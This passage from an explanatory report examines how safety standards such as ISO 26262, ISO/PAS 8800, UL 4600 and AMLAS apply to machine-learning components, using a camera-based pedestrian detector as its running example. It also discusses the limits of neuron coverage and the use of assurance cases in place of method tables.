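| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A music recommender on a separate computer |

At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class because isolation prevents the AI from affecting safety. At all other levels, Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and Class III has no adequate set. The model may continue to learn during use only at level D. At the higher levels, all training must take place during development, because a model that kept learning on the road would differ from the one the developers tested.

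ISO/IEC apply the scheme to a car with a deep neural network that processes camera images. They assign the network to level A1, because the car can act on its output without a human decision, and to Class II. A pedestrian detector would have the same level and class. The Class II assignment depends on seven properties that the developers need to address, including how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image, whether the network works on inputs between its training examples, and whether small disturbances can change its output. For each property, they look for methods and measures to address it. In one labelling example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third re-marks a random 10% of the images.

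Such checks should improve the labels, but they do not show how often the trained network will miss a pedestrian. Class II requires additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and listing methods that address a property is easier than showing that they achieve it. Ladkin (2024), commenting on TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says it is an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. If he is right, the camera network's place in Class II depends on confidence in methods whose effect is still uncertain, and a more sceptical engineer could put it in Class III.

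A designer can also change the usage level without changing the network. Suppose a separate radar system, developed under existing standards, can stop the car by itself and provides all the risk reduction the car needs. The camera network then only adds protection, and the risk stays acceptable even if it fails, which corresponds to level C. Engineers have long put a simple safety system beside a complex controller in this way, but it helps only if the radar can do the job alone.

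The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes, so they may soon have more force than a technical report can give them. According to a scope statement in the ISO/IEC draft material, the standard will apply to Class I software, and to Class II software when combined with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope on a BSI page also includes Class III, but the sentence contains leftover wording from an earlier version, so the committee may not have settled how to treat that class. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1, completed its enquiry stage in May 2025 and was listed for publication on 7 September 2026.

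### Did the old methods work?

ISO/IEC TR 5469 says there is a "robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures in conventional systems. Engineers have described many techniques for this, but it is harder to establish whether following a standard built from them makes software safer, and by how much.

IEC's 1997 draft claims that, other things being equal, highly recommended techniques are more effective than recommended ones, but it presents no measurements alongside the grades. It also says that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity, and that no general formula exists for combining them. The catalogue of techniques mostly gives an aim, a description and references, though it does base its advice about choosing a well-tried compiler on "experience from many projects".

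Each step up the SIL scale is meant to make dangerous failures ten times rarer. For software, a step up mainly means more techniques and stricter recommendations, and nobody has shown that these produce a tenfold reduction. The British study of 34 control-system incidents shows when the mistakes occurred but not whether the recommended techniques would have prevented them.

Long before committees turned to machine learning, Pfleeger, Fenton and Page found little objective evidence that the more than 250 existing software engineering standards improved software (*Evaluating Software Engineering Standards*, 1994). Those standards mostly prescribed the development process, on the assumption that a good process leads to a good product, whereas standards in other branches of engineering often specify tests that the finished product must pass.

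A committee of the US National Research Council (2007) found in *Software for Dependable Systems* that there was too little data on software failures and on how well different development methods work. It recommended that developers state explicitly what their system must achieve and provide evidence that it does, since following a prescribed process is not sufficient evidence by itself. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2015) reported on a workshop about how to test software safety standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. They consider relying on a standard without knowing whether it works to be an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects the data.

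None of these works shows that the methods fail. The methods are hard to test fairly because companies rarely build the same system both with and without a standard, and serious software failures are rare and often confidential. Many of the techniques are also plausible, since reviewers do find mistakes in code and a second sensor helps when the first one breaks.

The best evidence for the standards comes from aviation. Since the 1980s, developers of airliner software have followed DO-178, guidance from the US aviation body RTCA that grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. Graydon and Holloway themselves acknowledge aviation software's excellent safety record. Airliners have flown with millions of lines of certified code for decades, and defenders of the guidance point out that no fatal airliner crash is known to have resulted from code that departed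 from its requirements.

It is weaker as evidence for a particular level of safety. Suppose one type of aircraft flies 100 million hours without an accident caused by its software. By a standard statistical rule, an engineer can then be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3 divided by the number of hours:

3 / 100,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is still 30 times higher than the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that aircraft makers use for key components. The true rate may well be lower, but this record is not enough to establish that.

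The record also cannot separate the effect of DO-178 from that of other safeguards, because aircraft have trained pilots, duplicated systems and independent accident investigators, and their makers introduce new technology slowly. Comparing the levels of the guidance is one way to isolate its effect. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reported on British examinations of aircraft code that developers had already taken through DO-178B, the edition then in force. The analysts still found errors that affected safety, and they saw no clear difference between level A and level B software, although level A demands stricter test coverage. This casts doubt on the idea that each additional requirement brings a measurable gain, but it does not settle the matter, because the analysts counted errors in the code rather than accidents and such comparisons are rare.

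The defenders' claim also leaves out mistakes in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The software worked as specified, but the specification was dangerous. The requirements for a trained pedestrian detector can contain the same kind of mistake, because its developers cannot fully specify what it should recognise.

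The record of success is for DO-178, not IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. The aviation guidance mostly sets objectives and lets the developer choose the techniques, so its success only indirectly supports the tables of methods in the other two standards. The record also comes from conventional code. Radlak and colleagues note that Salay and colleagues examined which ISO 26262 techniques could apply to machine learning but did not assess how well they would work against the new kinds of failure.

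## Where the borrowed methods stop working for trained models

In 2017 Salay and colleagues assessed how much of ISO 26262 a developer can still follow when a component is a trained model. They used the first edition, from 2011, whose software part specifies 75 development techniques. Thirty-four concern individual units, the smallest pieces of software that engineers design and test separately, and the other 41 concern the architecture that connects the units. Salay and colleagues assumed that developers would train individual units and program the connections by hand, so their published figures cover only the 34 techniques for units.

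### Sorting the 34 techniques

Salay and colleagues sorted the techniques into three groups. Developers can apply the first group to a trained model unchanged, mostly because these techniques, such as testing at boundary values, involve only a unit's inputs and outputs. Techniques in the second group need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, reviewers follow a program step by step, which they cannot do with a neural network. Techniques in the third group, such as the rule against using one variable name for two purposes, make sense only for code. About 40% of all the techniques fell into this third group, as did about 40% of the highly recommended ones.

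A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed every software requirement in the same edition and explained their verdicts in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. The total rose to 83 techniques, apparently because they added eight topics for coding guidelines, but the number for units stayed at 34.

| Unit-level techniques | Number | Verdict for a trained model (2018) |
|---|---|---|
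| Notations for describing the design | 4 | Usable, though no standard notation may exist yet |
| Rules for writing source code | 10 | Not usable |
| Verification, such as inspection and formal proof | 8 | Mostly usable in principle, if people can interpret the model |
| Types of unit test | 5 | Four usable, some with changes |
| Ways to derive test cases | 4 | Usable where at least a partial specification exists |
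| Measures of structural coverage | 3 | Not directly usable for neural networks |

Salay and colleagues also noticed that the highly recommended techniques that remain usable are mostly at the lower integrity levels. They did not explain this, but a count in *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) suggests a reason. At ASIL D, ISO highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques. Since 13 or 14 of the 34 do not apply to trained models and only seven are outside the highly recommended list, at least six of the 27 must be unusable. Henriksson and colleagues list seven more techniques that need adapting. At ASIL A, the list is shorter and contains a larger share of general techniques, such as testing against the requirements. As the integrity level rises, ISO adds more rules written for code, which are less helpful to developers of trained models.

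The 40% figure depends on judgement. Salay and colleagues first classed the back-to-back test, which compares a design model with the code made from it, as adaptable, but a year later Salay and Czarnecki called it inapplicable. Henriksson and colleagues are more lenient about rules such as initialising variables. They think these rules help people understand a unit and also matter when the unit contains machine learning. Mohseni and colleagues repeat the 40% figure without doing their own count.

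Later work supports the general conclusion more than the exact number. *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications* (Rabe, 2021) cites several publications which argue that developers cannot build machine-learning applications under the prescribed process without modifying it. ISO issued a second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018, so the percentages may have changed. But CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, still says the standard lacks life-cycle phases, test methods and safety requirements for machine learning.

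### What specifies a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki attribute most of the trouble to two things that a trained model usually lacks: a complete specification and an inner structure that people can interpret. They calculated how many verification and testing techniques survive without each of them. For an integrity level a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over the techniques m. C(m) is 1 if the technique still works and 0 if it does not, and R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended technique and 1 for a recommended one. Without a specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing survive, averaged over the four levels, even if people can interpret the model. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 26% of verification and 97% of testing survive. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that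 case, but it cannot exceed 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

The specification is missing because "pedestrian" is a human category, and people learn such categories partly from examples. Salay and Czarnecki try to define it with rules. Under their first rule, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This omits a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose head is behind a road sign. A second rule, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, also fits a postbox. Even the first rule has what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem, because a computer can't use it until someone defines a leg and an arm, which are as hard to define as a pedestrian.

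A set of training images cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible case and the images do not. Training does not verify the model either, because the algorithm adjusts the model to fit those same images.

This difficulty comes from the task, so a hand-written pedestrian detector would have it too. Salay and colleagues concluded that such tasks may require machine learning, and that ISO should relax its demand for a complete specification for them. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate that lets a developer train a component only if a programmed one cannot do the job. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" passes the gate, but "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" does not, because engineers can specify that task precisely and build the detector with radar or lidar.

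The second requirement is also stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. It may be enough for a car that only has to avoid collisions, but not for one that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit when a crash is unavoidable. A planner also benefits from knowing which objects are people, because people move less predictably than objects that only obey simple physical laws.

### Tracing a miss to a requirement

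Suppose the detector misses a man in a wheelchair. In a conventional program, an assessor could find the code that rejected him and trace it to a requirement, or discover that nobody had written one. An assessor cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights and no identifiable group of them implements a requirement about wheelchair users.

Researchers have developed methods to show what a network responds to. Mohseni and colleagues describe one that highlighted lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles when its developers applied it to a network trained to steer a car. Such methods help find mistakes, but Mohseni and colleagues note that nobody has proven them complete enough for traceability. Designers mainly use them to improve their networks, and rarely to support a safety assessment. Salay and Czarnecki warn against systems that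 generate a plausible, human-sounding justification for an answer, because the justification may not match what the network computed.

If developers cannot trace how a pedestrian detector reaches its output, it can pass a test for the wrong reason without their noticing. In one data set, for example, average image brightness might correlate with the presence of pedestrians. A detector that relied on brightness would pass tests on that data but could fail on another street. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, but they concede that this also depends on interpreting the model.

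The two functional safety experts whom Henriksson and colleagues interviewed suggested placing requirements on the training process and the network's design instead. An assessor could trace these requirements to see how the team built the detector, but they wouldn't establish whether it finds people in wheelchairs.

### Dividing the system into units

ISO 26262 tells engineers to divide software into small units, each with a clear purpose. Assessors can then understand one unit at a time and combine their findings into a conclusion about the whole system.

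End-to-end learning removes the separate components that engineers specify and test. Salay and colleagues discuss a 2016 experiment in which Bojarski and others at Nvidia trained a single network to turn raw camera images into steering commands, with no separate lane detector or path planner. A car built entirely this way would have no pedestrian detector either, so engineers would have no component they could require to find people within 50 metres, and no detector output to compare with labelled images.

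Researchers might still find a group of neurons that responds to pedestrians. But nobody designed that group. It emerged during training, and a slightly different training set could change it arbitrarily, so evidence about it might not hold after retraining. Salay and colleagues regard the network's architecture, meaning its layers and connections, as a general-purpose mechanism for running the model, because training determines what the model does. They also cite theoretical work in which end-to-end learning sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture.

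They recommended that ISO allow machine learning only in individual components. This would keep more of the standard usable but would exclude the single-network designs that some developers of automated cars already use. For a car with such a design, the 40% figure is too optimistic, because many of the 41 architectural techniques would also have nothing to apply to. The same problem can arise when a conventional architecture contains a single very large component.

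### Reading the model

Some trained models are fairly easy to read. For example, a Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities, might forecast the weather using variables labelled "temperature" and "precipitation type". If a pedestrian detector were this readable, reviewers could find bad logic even without a specification, since everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. But more powerful models are usually harder to interpret, so a team working with camera images would probably have to justify using a neural network.

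The testing techniques carry over to trained models, and their score of 97% suggests that a developer can compensate with tests, but the pass criterion causes difficulty. ISO 26262 treats every failed software test as serious, at every ASIL, because a programmer can remove any error that a test reveals. A trained detector, however, normally fails on some of its test images. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a very low failure rate would be acceptable in a hardware component, where engineers cannot eliminate random failures.

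### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Programmers measure structural coverage to find which parts of a program their tests have missed. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of branches taken at decision points. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a statement, either the tests are incomplete or the program contains code nobody asked for.

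These measures reveal little about a neural network, because the code that runs it performs much the same calculations for every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested. They proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, it is

coverage(T) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

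The same single input covered less than 10% of the neurons. *DeepXplore* compares each neuron to a statement in a program, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage.

Pei and colleagues used the measure to generate tests. Their tool starts with several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It changes the image in small steps, calculated to make one network disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. A disagreement indicates a probable error, so nobody has to label the new image. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, about one per second on a laptop. One network, built on Nvidia's end-to-end steering design, correctly turned left in one image but turned right into the guardrail in a slightly darker version.

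These results are good evidence for the search method but weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because the tool was also looking for disagreements. Pei and colleagues themselves write that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

Criticism of neuron coverage followed quickly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% coverage, and reports that errors in unusual cases remained after full coverage. Twenty-five images are too few to test a pedestrian detector before release. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets designed to raise coverage and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural images.

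Comparing neurons to program statements probably fails because a programmer writes each statement for a purpose, so running it once tests something specific. A neuron contributes to many different answers, and its effect depends on which other neurons are active, so activating it once leaves nearly all of those combinations untested. Statement coverage may also be a weak measure of test quality, but a statement that no test has run at least gives the programmer something definite to investigate, whereas an inactive neuron does not point to any missing requirement.

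ISO (2020) nevertheless included neuron coverage in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, published that November. Clause 9.2.2 covers it, followed by five related measures and a clause on the effectiveness of such measures. The consultancy Johner Institute complains in a review that each measure gets only a couple of sentences, with no explanation of its validity. The reviewers also point out that the document counts a neuron as active when its output is above zero. This can work for networks whose neurons often output exactly zero, but the output of a sigmoid neuron is always positive, so any single image would give 100% coverage.

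The document is a technical report, so it cannot require anyone to use the measure, but a committee still published it while the measure's value was in dispute. In 2018, Henriksson and colleagues' two experts had already called a network's branch coverage irrelevant. They wanted to know instead how much the network's output changes when the input changes slightly. A slight change of this kind caused the failure on the darkened road image.

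### Stating requirements by intent

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO define its techniques by their intent and maturity. For example, the rule against reusing variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. ISO could instead ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, which would also allow programming styles that the current tables neglect.

Deciding what counts as an accepted method is difficult, as structural coverage illustrates. In ISO 26262, the stated intent of structural coverage is to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the software does nothing unintended. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki concluded that developers could achieve this intent for neural networks with similar measures, such as neuron coverage. Within about two years, Harel-Canada and colleagues had evidence against neuron coverage. When a standard states a rule by its intent,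 somebody therefore needs to show that each substitute achieves that intent. For conventional code, committees can refer to decades of use, but Salay and Czarnecki admit that most good practices in machine learning have yet to reach consensus.

### Partial specifications

Their more concrete proposal is to specify whatever engineers can. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input and output of the model must satisfy, even though it does not determine the right answer in every case. The height limit is one example. Another kind is an invariant, a change g to the image I that should leave the detector's answer F unchanged:

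F(g(I)) = F(I)

Moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right or adding snow to an image should not change the model's answer. Context can add constraints, for instance that a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Engineers can build such constraints into training, check the finished model against them, or use them to monitor its output on the road. An invariant also lets engineers create new tests without labelling more images. If a labelled image shows a pedestrian, the same image with snow added should get the same label. Developers often create the snow with another trained network, though, so someone has to check that it looks like real snow.

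Partial specifications do much less to prevent a missed pedestrian. A detector that never reports anyone satisfies the height limit, because it never reports a person who is too tall. It also satisfies every invariant, because its answer never changes. Only a sufficient condition, such as the rule about legs, arms and a head, requires the detector to report somebody, and such conditions raise the grounding problem. Salay and Czarnecki suggest expressing the rule as a wire-frame model of a body, which people can understand and a computer can compare with an image. But developers still train part of that model from examples, and a rule about standing figures does not cover the man in the wheelchair.

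### New phases and new integrity levels

Others would keep ISO 26262 and add the missing stages of development. Salay and Czarnecki drafted 12 new requirements, including verifying the data set, choosing an interpretable model and checking the training procedure for distribution shift. *A Systematic Approach to Enhancing ISO 26262* (Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke, 2024) proposes life-cycle phases and test methods specific to machine learning. Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, so the proposal comes partly from the car industry, which would have to follow it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also goes through the V-model phase by phase for trained components, which suggests that the V-model is still useful for planning the work.

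However, Iyenghar and colleagues limit their proposal to ASIL A and B. A failure to brake for a pedestrian in town gets ASIL C or D, so the proposal does not extend to a detector that controls emergency braking. Added phases also specify what a team should do and when, but not how much is enough. Salay and Czarnecki do not grade their 12 requirements by ASIL, and they say the content of many is still under active research. In *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), the self-driving truck developer Torc similarly complains that the standards it reviews call for systematic safety work on machine learning without prescribing specific techniques.

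A committee could try to fill this gap with new method tables that list techniques for collecting data, training and testing at each integrity level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why such tables would be hard to justify. A technique for AI at a given level should be as effective as the established techniques for programmed software at that level. Nobody can check this, because the standards don't specify how effective those techniques are. The standards' numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures.

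If a committee applied the targets to trained models anyway, the models would miss the strictest ones. A SIL 4 function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimate that models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 cases, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The best of these models would meet the target for SIL 2 but would be wrong at least ten times too often for SIL 4. The estimate dates from 2022 and varies with the task. A single wrong classification does not necessarily make the safety function fail, but it can if the model repeats the mistake on the next images.

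### Assurance cases in place of tables

Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with assurance cases, which have the same structure as safety cases but can also support claims about properties other than safety. A developer would first argue that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and then that other parts of the system limit the harm from the model's mistakes. Finally, the developer would argue that the probability of the model's dangerous failures has been reduced as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability meets a target.

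The main advantage is that the developer has to state assumptions that a table leaves implicit. In one of Adler and Klaes's examples, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine. This works only if it can sense their body heat through clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people wear. An assessor who ticks off techniques could easily miss this requirement. Developers can also attach measurements to the claims and check them once the product is in use, which the standard UL 4600 already includes.

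Adler and Klaes presented the idea to experts from industry, accident insurers and standards committees, who raised several objections. Two auditors may disagree about the same argument, and researchers have found no reliable way to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppliers may not want to reveal the details that a carmaker needs for its own case. Few people have both kinds of expertise, so these documents would be hard to write and audit. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper. The discussion did not include a trial in which auditors assessed the same product with both methods, so it cannot show which method catches more of the dangerous mistakes. Adler and Klaes recommend experimental projects to test the approach in practice.

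They also acknowledge that an assurance case helps people handle empirical evidence but cannot generate it. For the pedestrian detector, the claim about the target still needs a measured miss rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss, by the same statistical rule that applies to aircraft accidents.

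## What the new standards for vehicles, aircraft and industrial systems require

A measured miss rate is of little use until developers know what target it must meet and which data to measure it on. Four documents address this. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles. ANSI/UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. SAE and EUROCAE are still drafting ARP6983/ED-324 for aviation, as are ISO and IEC with TS 22440 for industrial systems in general.

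Anyone can buy the first two. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the aviation working group's seventh draft. In August 2025, EUROCAE opened the draft to outside comment for 45 days, and the final text may differ. Only statements of TS 22440's scope and purpose are public.

### A shared sequence of work

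The vehicle document and the aviation draft describe much the same stages of development, and a safety case under UL 4600 has to cover them too. Engineers turn the safety requirements for the whole car or aircraft into requirements for the model, and then into requirements for the data. They train the model, verify it on separate data and build it into the product. After release they monitor it. If they find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

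O'Brien's *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025) outlines PAS 8800 clause by clause for exida, a firm that assesses safety-critical products. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the aviation draft. It is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company. The table compares PAS 8800 and the aviation draft with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a research method that the University of York published in 2021.

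| Stage | ISO/PAS 8800 | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the model | Clause 9 | Requirements and architecture | Stages 1 and 2 |
| Data requirements | Clause 11 | Data management | Stage 3 |
| Training | Clause 10, on the choice of technology and development measures | Model design | Stage 4 |
| Verification | Clause 12 | Verification | Stage 5 |
| Integration | Clause 12 | Implementation on the aircraft's hardware and software | Stage 6 |
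| Monitoring in use | Clause 14 | No separate process listed | Error log, begun in stage 6 |

### The pedestrian detector under ISO/PAS 8800

PAS 8800 leaves the older car standards in place. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 still covers faults in the electronics and conventional software, while PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the models inside it. The paper's example, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, does not need ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector needs ISO 26262 for the chip that runs the network, ISO 21448 for detecting pedestrians in low sun, and PAS 8800 for the network and its training images.

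Werling and colleagues observe that the new part mostly concerns data and tools. It begins with the requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from: the function's purpose, the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, the properties that make it safe, the results of safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For the detector, the definition of inputs would state the camera's resolution, the weather and the light. A weakness that appears in operation might be that the detector often misses people pushing bicycles.

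*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), written before PAS 8800, shows how much a team must specify to turn "detect a pedestrian in the road" into a requirement it can test. The team has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the detector must find them, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something dangerous. Burton adds requirements for stable answers under small changes in lighting or sensor noise, and for accurate confidence scores. Among many detections with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct.

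The result might be that, within 50 metres, the detector must find 99.99% of pedestrians who are at least half visible, and must never miss the same person in more than three consecutive images. PAS 8800 does not supply such numbers. Werling and colleagues criticise it for assuming that the carmaker has already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. They argue that the older standards provide no way to do this for cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. They have an interest in stressing this gap because they offer their own framework to fill it, but a team using PAS 8800 alone would still lack a target miss rate.

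O'Brien lists four duties for the data: identify where they are insufficient, write requirements for the data sets, analyse their safety and verify them. She finds it can be unclear how to fulfil them, and recommends starting with the factors that affect the model's performance, such as light, distance and clothing. A team can then check that the training and test images cover the full range of each factor, and that the car uses the detector only within that range. Comparing pixels is not enough, because two street scenes can have similar pixels although only one has a person in the road. A team checking the factors would notice that wheelchair users are missing from the images, provided someone had listed wheelchairs as a factor.

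*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) interprets PAS 8800 as also requiring synthetic scenarios of rare situations to expose gaps in the data and the model. The team could, for example, render a wheelchair user at dusk in a simulator, but it would still have to show that the detector responds to the rendered scene as it would to a real one.

Clause 12 of PAS 8800 calls for testing the model alone and then within the system. O'Brien quotes a note that the analysis of requirements for machine learning "relies on statistical tests". This approach removes one obstacle posed by ISO 26262, which treats every failed software test as serious. Under PAS 8800, a detector can fail on some images and still pass if its performance meets the requirement.

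The document leaves the choice of statistical method open. One method that O'Brien suggests, and helped develop, predicts the failure rate in a new operational design domain O from failures in separate contexts x:

λ(O) = Σ λ(x) · p(x in O)

Here λ(x) is the failure rate in a context and p(x in O) is how often that context occurs. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 500 by night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029, or about 1 in 3,400. In a town where 40% happen at night, the same detector misses about 1 in 1,160. Burton cautions that nobody can fully know how often each situation occurs on open roads, so any overall rate is an approximation. The rate also cannot account for contexts the team has not thought of.

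Clause 13, on safety analysis, borrows most directly from established safety engineering. O'Brien lists failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways a part can fail and the consequences of each, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes. For the detector, one branch of a fault tree might combine a dark coat, a wet road and a radar mounted slightly off its axis.

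After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must have a process to keep the AI safe, evaluate safety-related events on the road and act on them where necessary. After a near miss with a wheelchair user, for example, the manufacturer might collect new images, retrain the network and verify it again.

O'Brien considers this openness both a strength and a weakness, because companies can develop their own techniques but the industry has not agreed on how to show that a company has reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level. Developers have had to look elsewhere for help interpreting the standards. Months before PAS 8800 appeared, SAE published Burton (2024), *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Safety Standards*, a guide to the emerging standards that includes an example of a learned perception function.

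### The same detector under UL 4600

UL 4600 borrows the safety case from industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and railways, and applies it to products that operate without a human driver. The developer must write a safety case for the complete vehicle, and an independent assessor examines it. The standard lists common pitfalls and the topics the case should cover, graded from mandatory to recommended. Machine learning is one group of topics, alongside others such as sensors, maintenance and interaction with other road users. The standard does not prescribe a development process, a type of model or a maximum accident rate.

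For the pedestrian detector, the case would start from the claim that the car is acceptably safe in a particular town. A narrower claim would be that the car rarely hits pedestrians, which would depend on the detector, the radar, the brakes and the car's speed. The developer might argue that it is acceptable for the detector to miss 1 person in 10,000 because the radar finds most of the people the detector misses. An assessor would ask for evidence that the two sensors do not fail in the same situations.

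| Question about the detector | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What miss rate is acceptable? | The team takes it from earlier work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | The developer argues for a rate within the case for the whole car |
| What if few training images show wheelchair users? | The analysis and verification of the data set should reveal the gap | The developer must defend the claim that the detector covers the people in that town |
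| What if the team adopts a new training method? | It fits the method into the required activities | It changes the argument and supplies new evidence |
| What happens after a miss on the road? | The manufacturer evaluates the event and acts if necessary | The developer also checks whether a claim in the case is now false |

The last row depends on what UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. For example, the developer could count how often the radar detects a pedestrian before the camera does. If the safety case relies on this happening once in 10,000 encounters and the cars on the road record it five times as often, the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer then has to improve the car or revise the argument. These indicators can reveal a problem before it causes an accident, but only if another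 sensor or a later review can detect the error.

### Rules to check and arguments to judge

Prescriptive standards require developers to carry out specific activities, while goal-based standards require them to show that they have met stated goals. Prescribed activities are easier to check. An assessor can ask for the data requirements, the safety analysis and the verification report, and if one is missing, the team has not complied. Two assessors will usually agree about this. A carmaker can copy the same list into a supplier's contract, and a regulator can act on a missing report without first proving a statistical case. The list also helps companies new to safety work, which might not know what they need to show.

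Goal-based standards work better when methods change quickly. If a standard had required neuron coverage in 2018, developers would have had to keep measuring it until the next revision, even after experiments linked higher coverage to fewer detected defects. Under UL 4600, a developer could have replaced it at once. But a developer could also have offered full neuron coverage as proof of thorough testing, and only an assessor who followed the research would have objected. The advantage of goal-based standards therefore depends on how quickly assessors learn of new findings.

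*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes PAS 8800 as setting objectives and process requirements while leaving the methods open. Like UL 4600, PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument, in clause 8. An assessor can easily confirm that a team analysed its data set, but deciding whether the analysis was good enough takes expert judgement under either standard. UL 4600 also has a checklist of mandatory topics. The two standards are compatible, so a carmaker could use PAS 8800 to organise the work on the detector and UL 4600 to argue that the whole car is safe.

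### AMLAS and the argument at each stage

AMLAS gives developers a structure for writing a safety argument for a trained model. At each of its six stages, they fill in a ready-made pattern of claims with their own evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing claims and evidence as a diagram, and that few software tools support the work.

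Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe the stages. In the first, the team defines the model's role and receives the safety requirements that apply to it. In the second, it translates them into terms a machine-learning engineer can use, such as acceptable rates of missed and false detections. The third stage sets requirements for the data under four headings:

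- Relevance concerns whether the data match the place of use, for example whether they come from the same type of camera as the product's.
- Accuracy concerns the labels. In a medical example, at least three experts check each image of a skin lesion.
- Balance concerns how often each kind of case occurs in the data.
- Completeness concerns coverage, so a security camera that runs all day needs images from both day and night.

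The fourth stage is training, the fifth is verification by a separate team, and the sixth is integration into the product, where the team also sets up a log of the model's errors. For the pedestrian detector, the team might argue in the third stage that the images cover all relevant pedestrians, and support this with a count for each group. If verification then shows that the detector misses people in wheelchairs, the team has to return to the data and revise that argument.

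AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct. If the carmaker never noticed that the car can approach a crossing too fast, even a flawless argument about the detector will not address that hazard. York's companion method, SACE, covers the complete autonomous system and its surroundings. Few complete examples of either method are public. One is SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for pedestrians whose developers followed AMLAS and published the safety case for its learned detector. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites SMIRK.

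### Extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning

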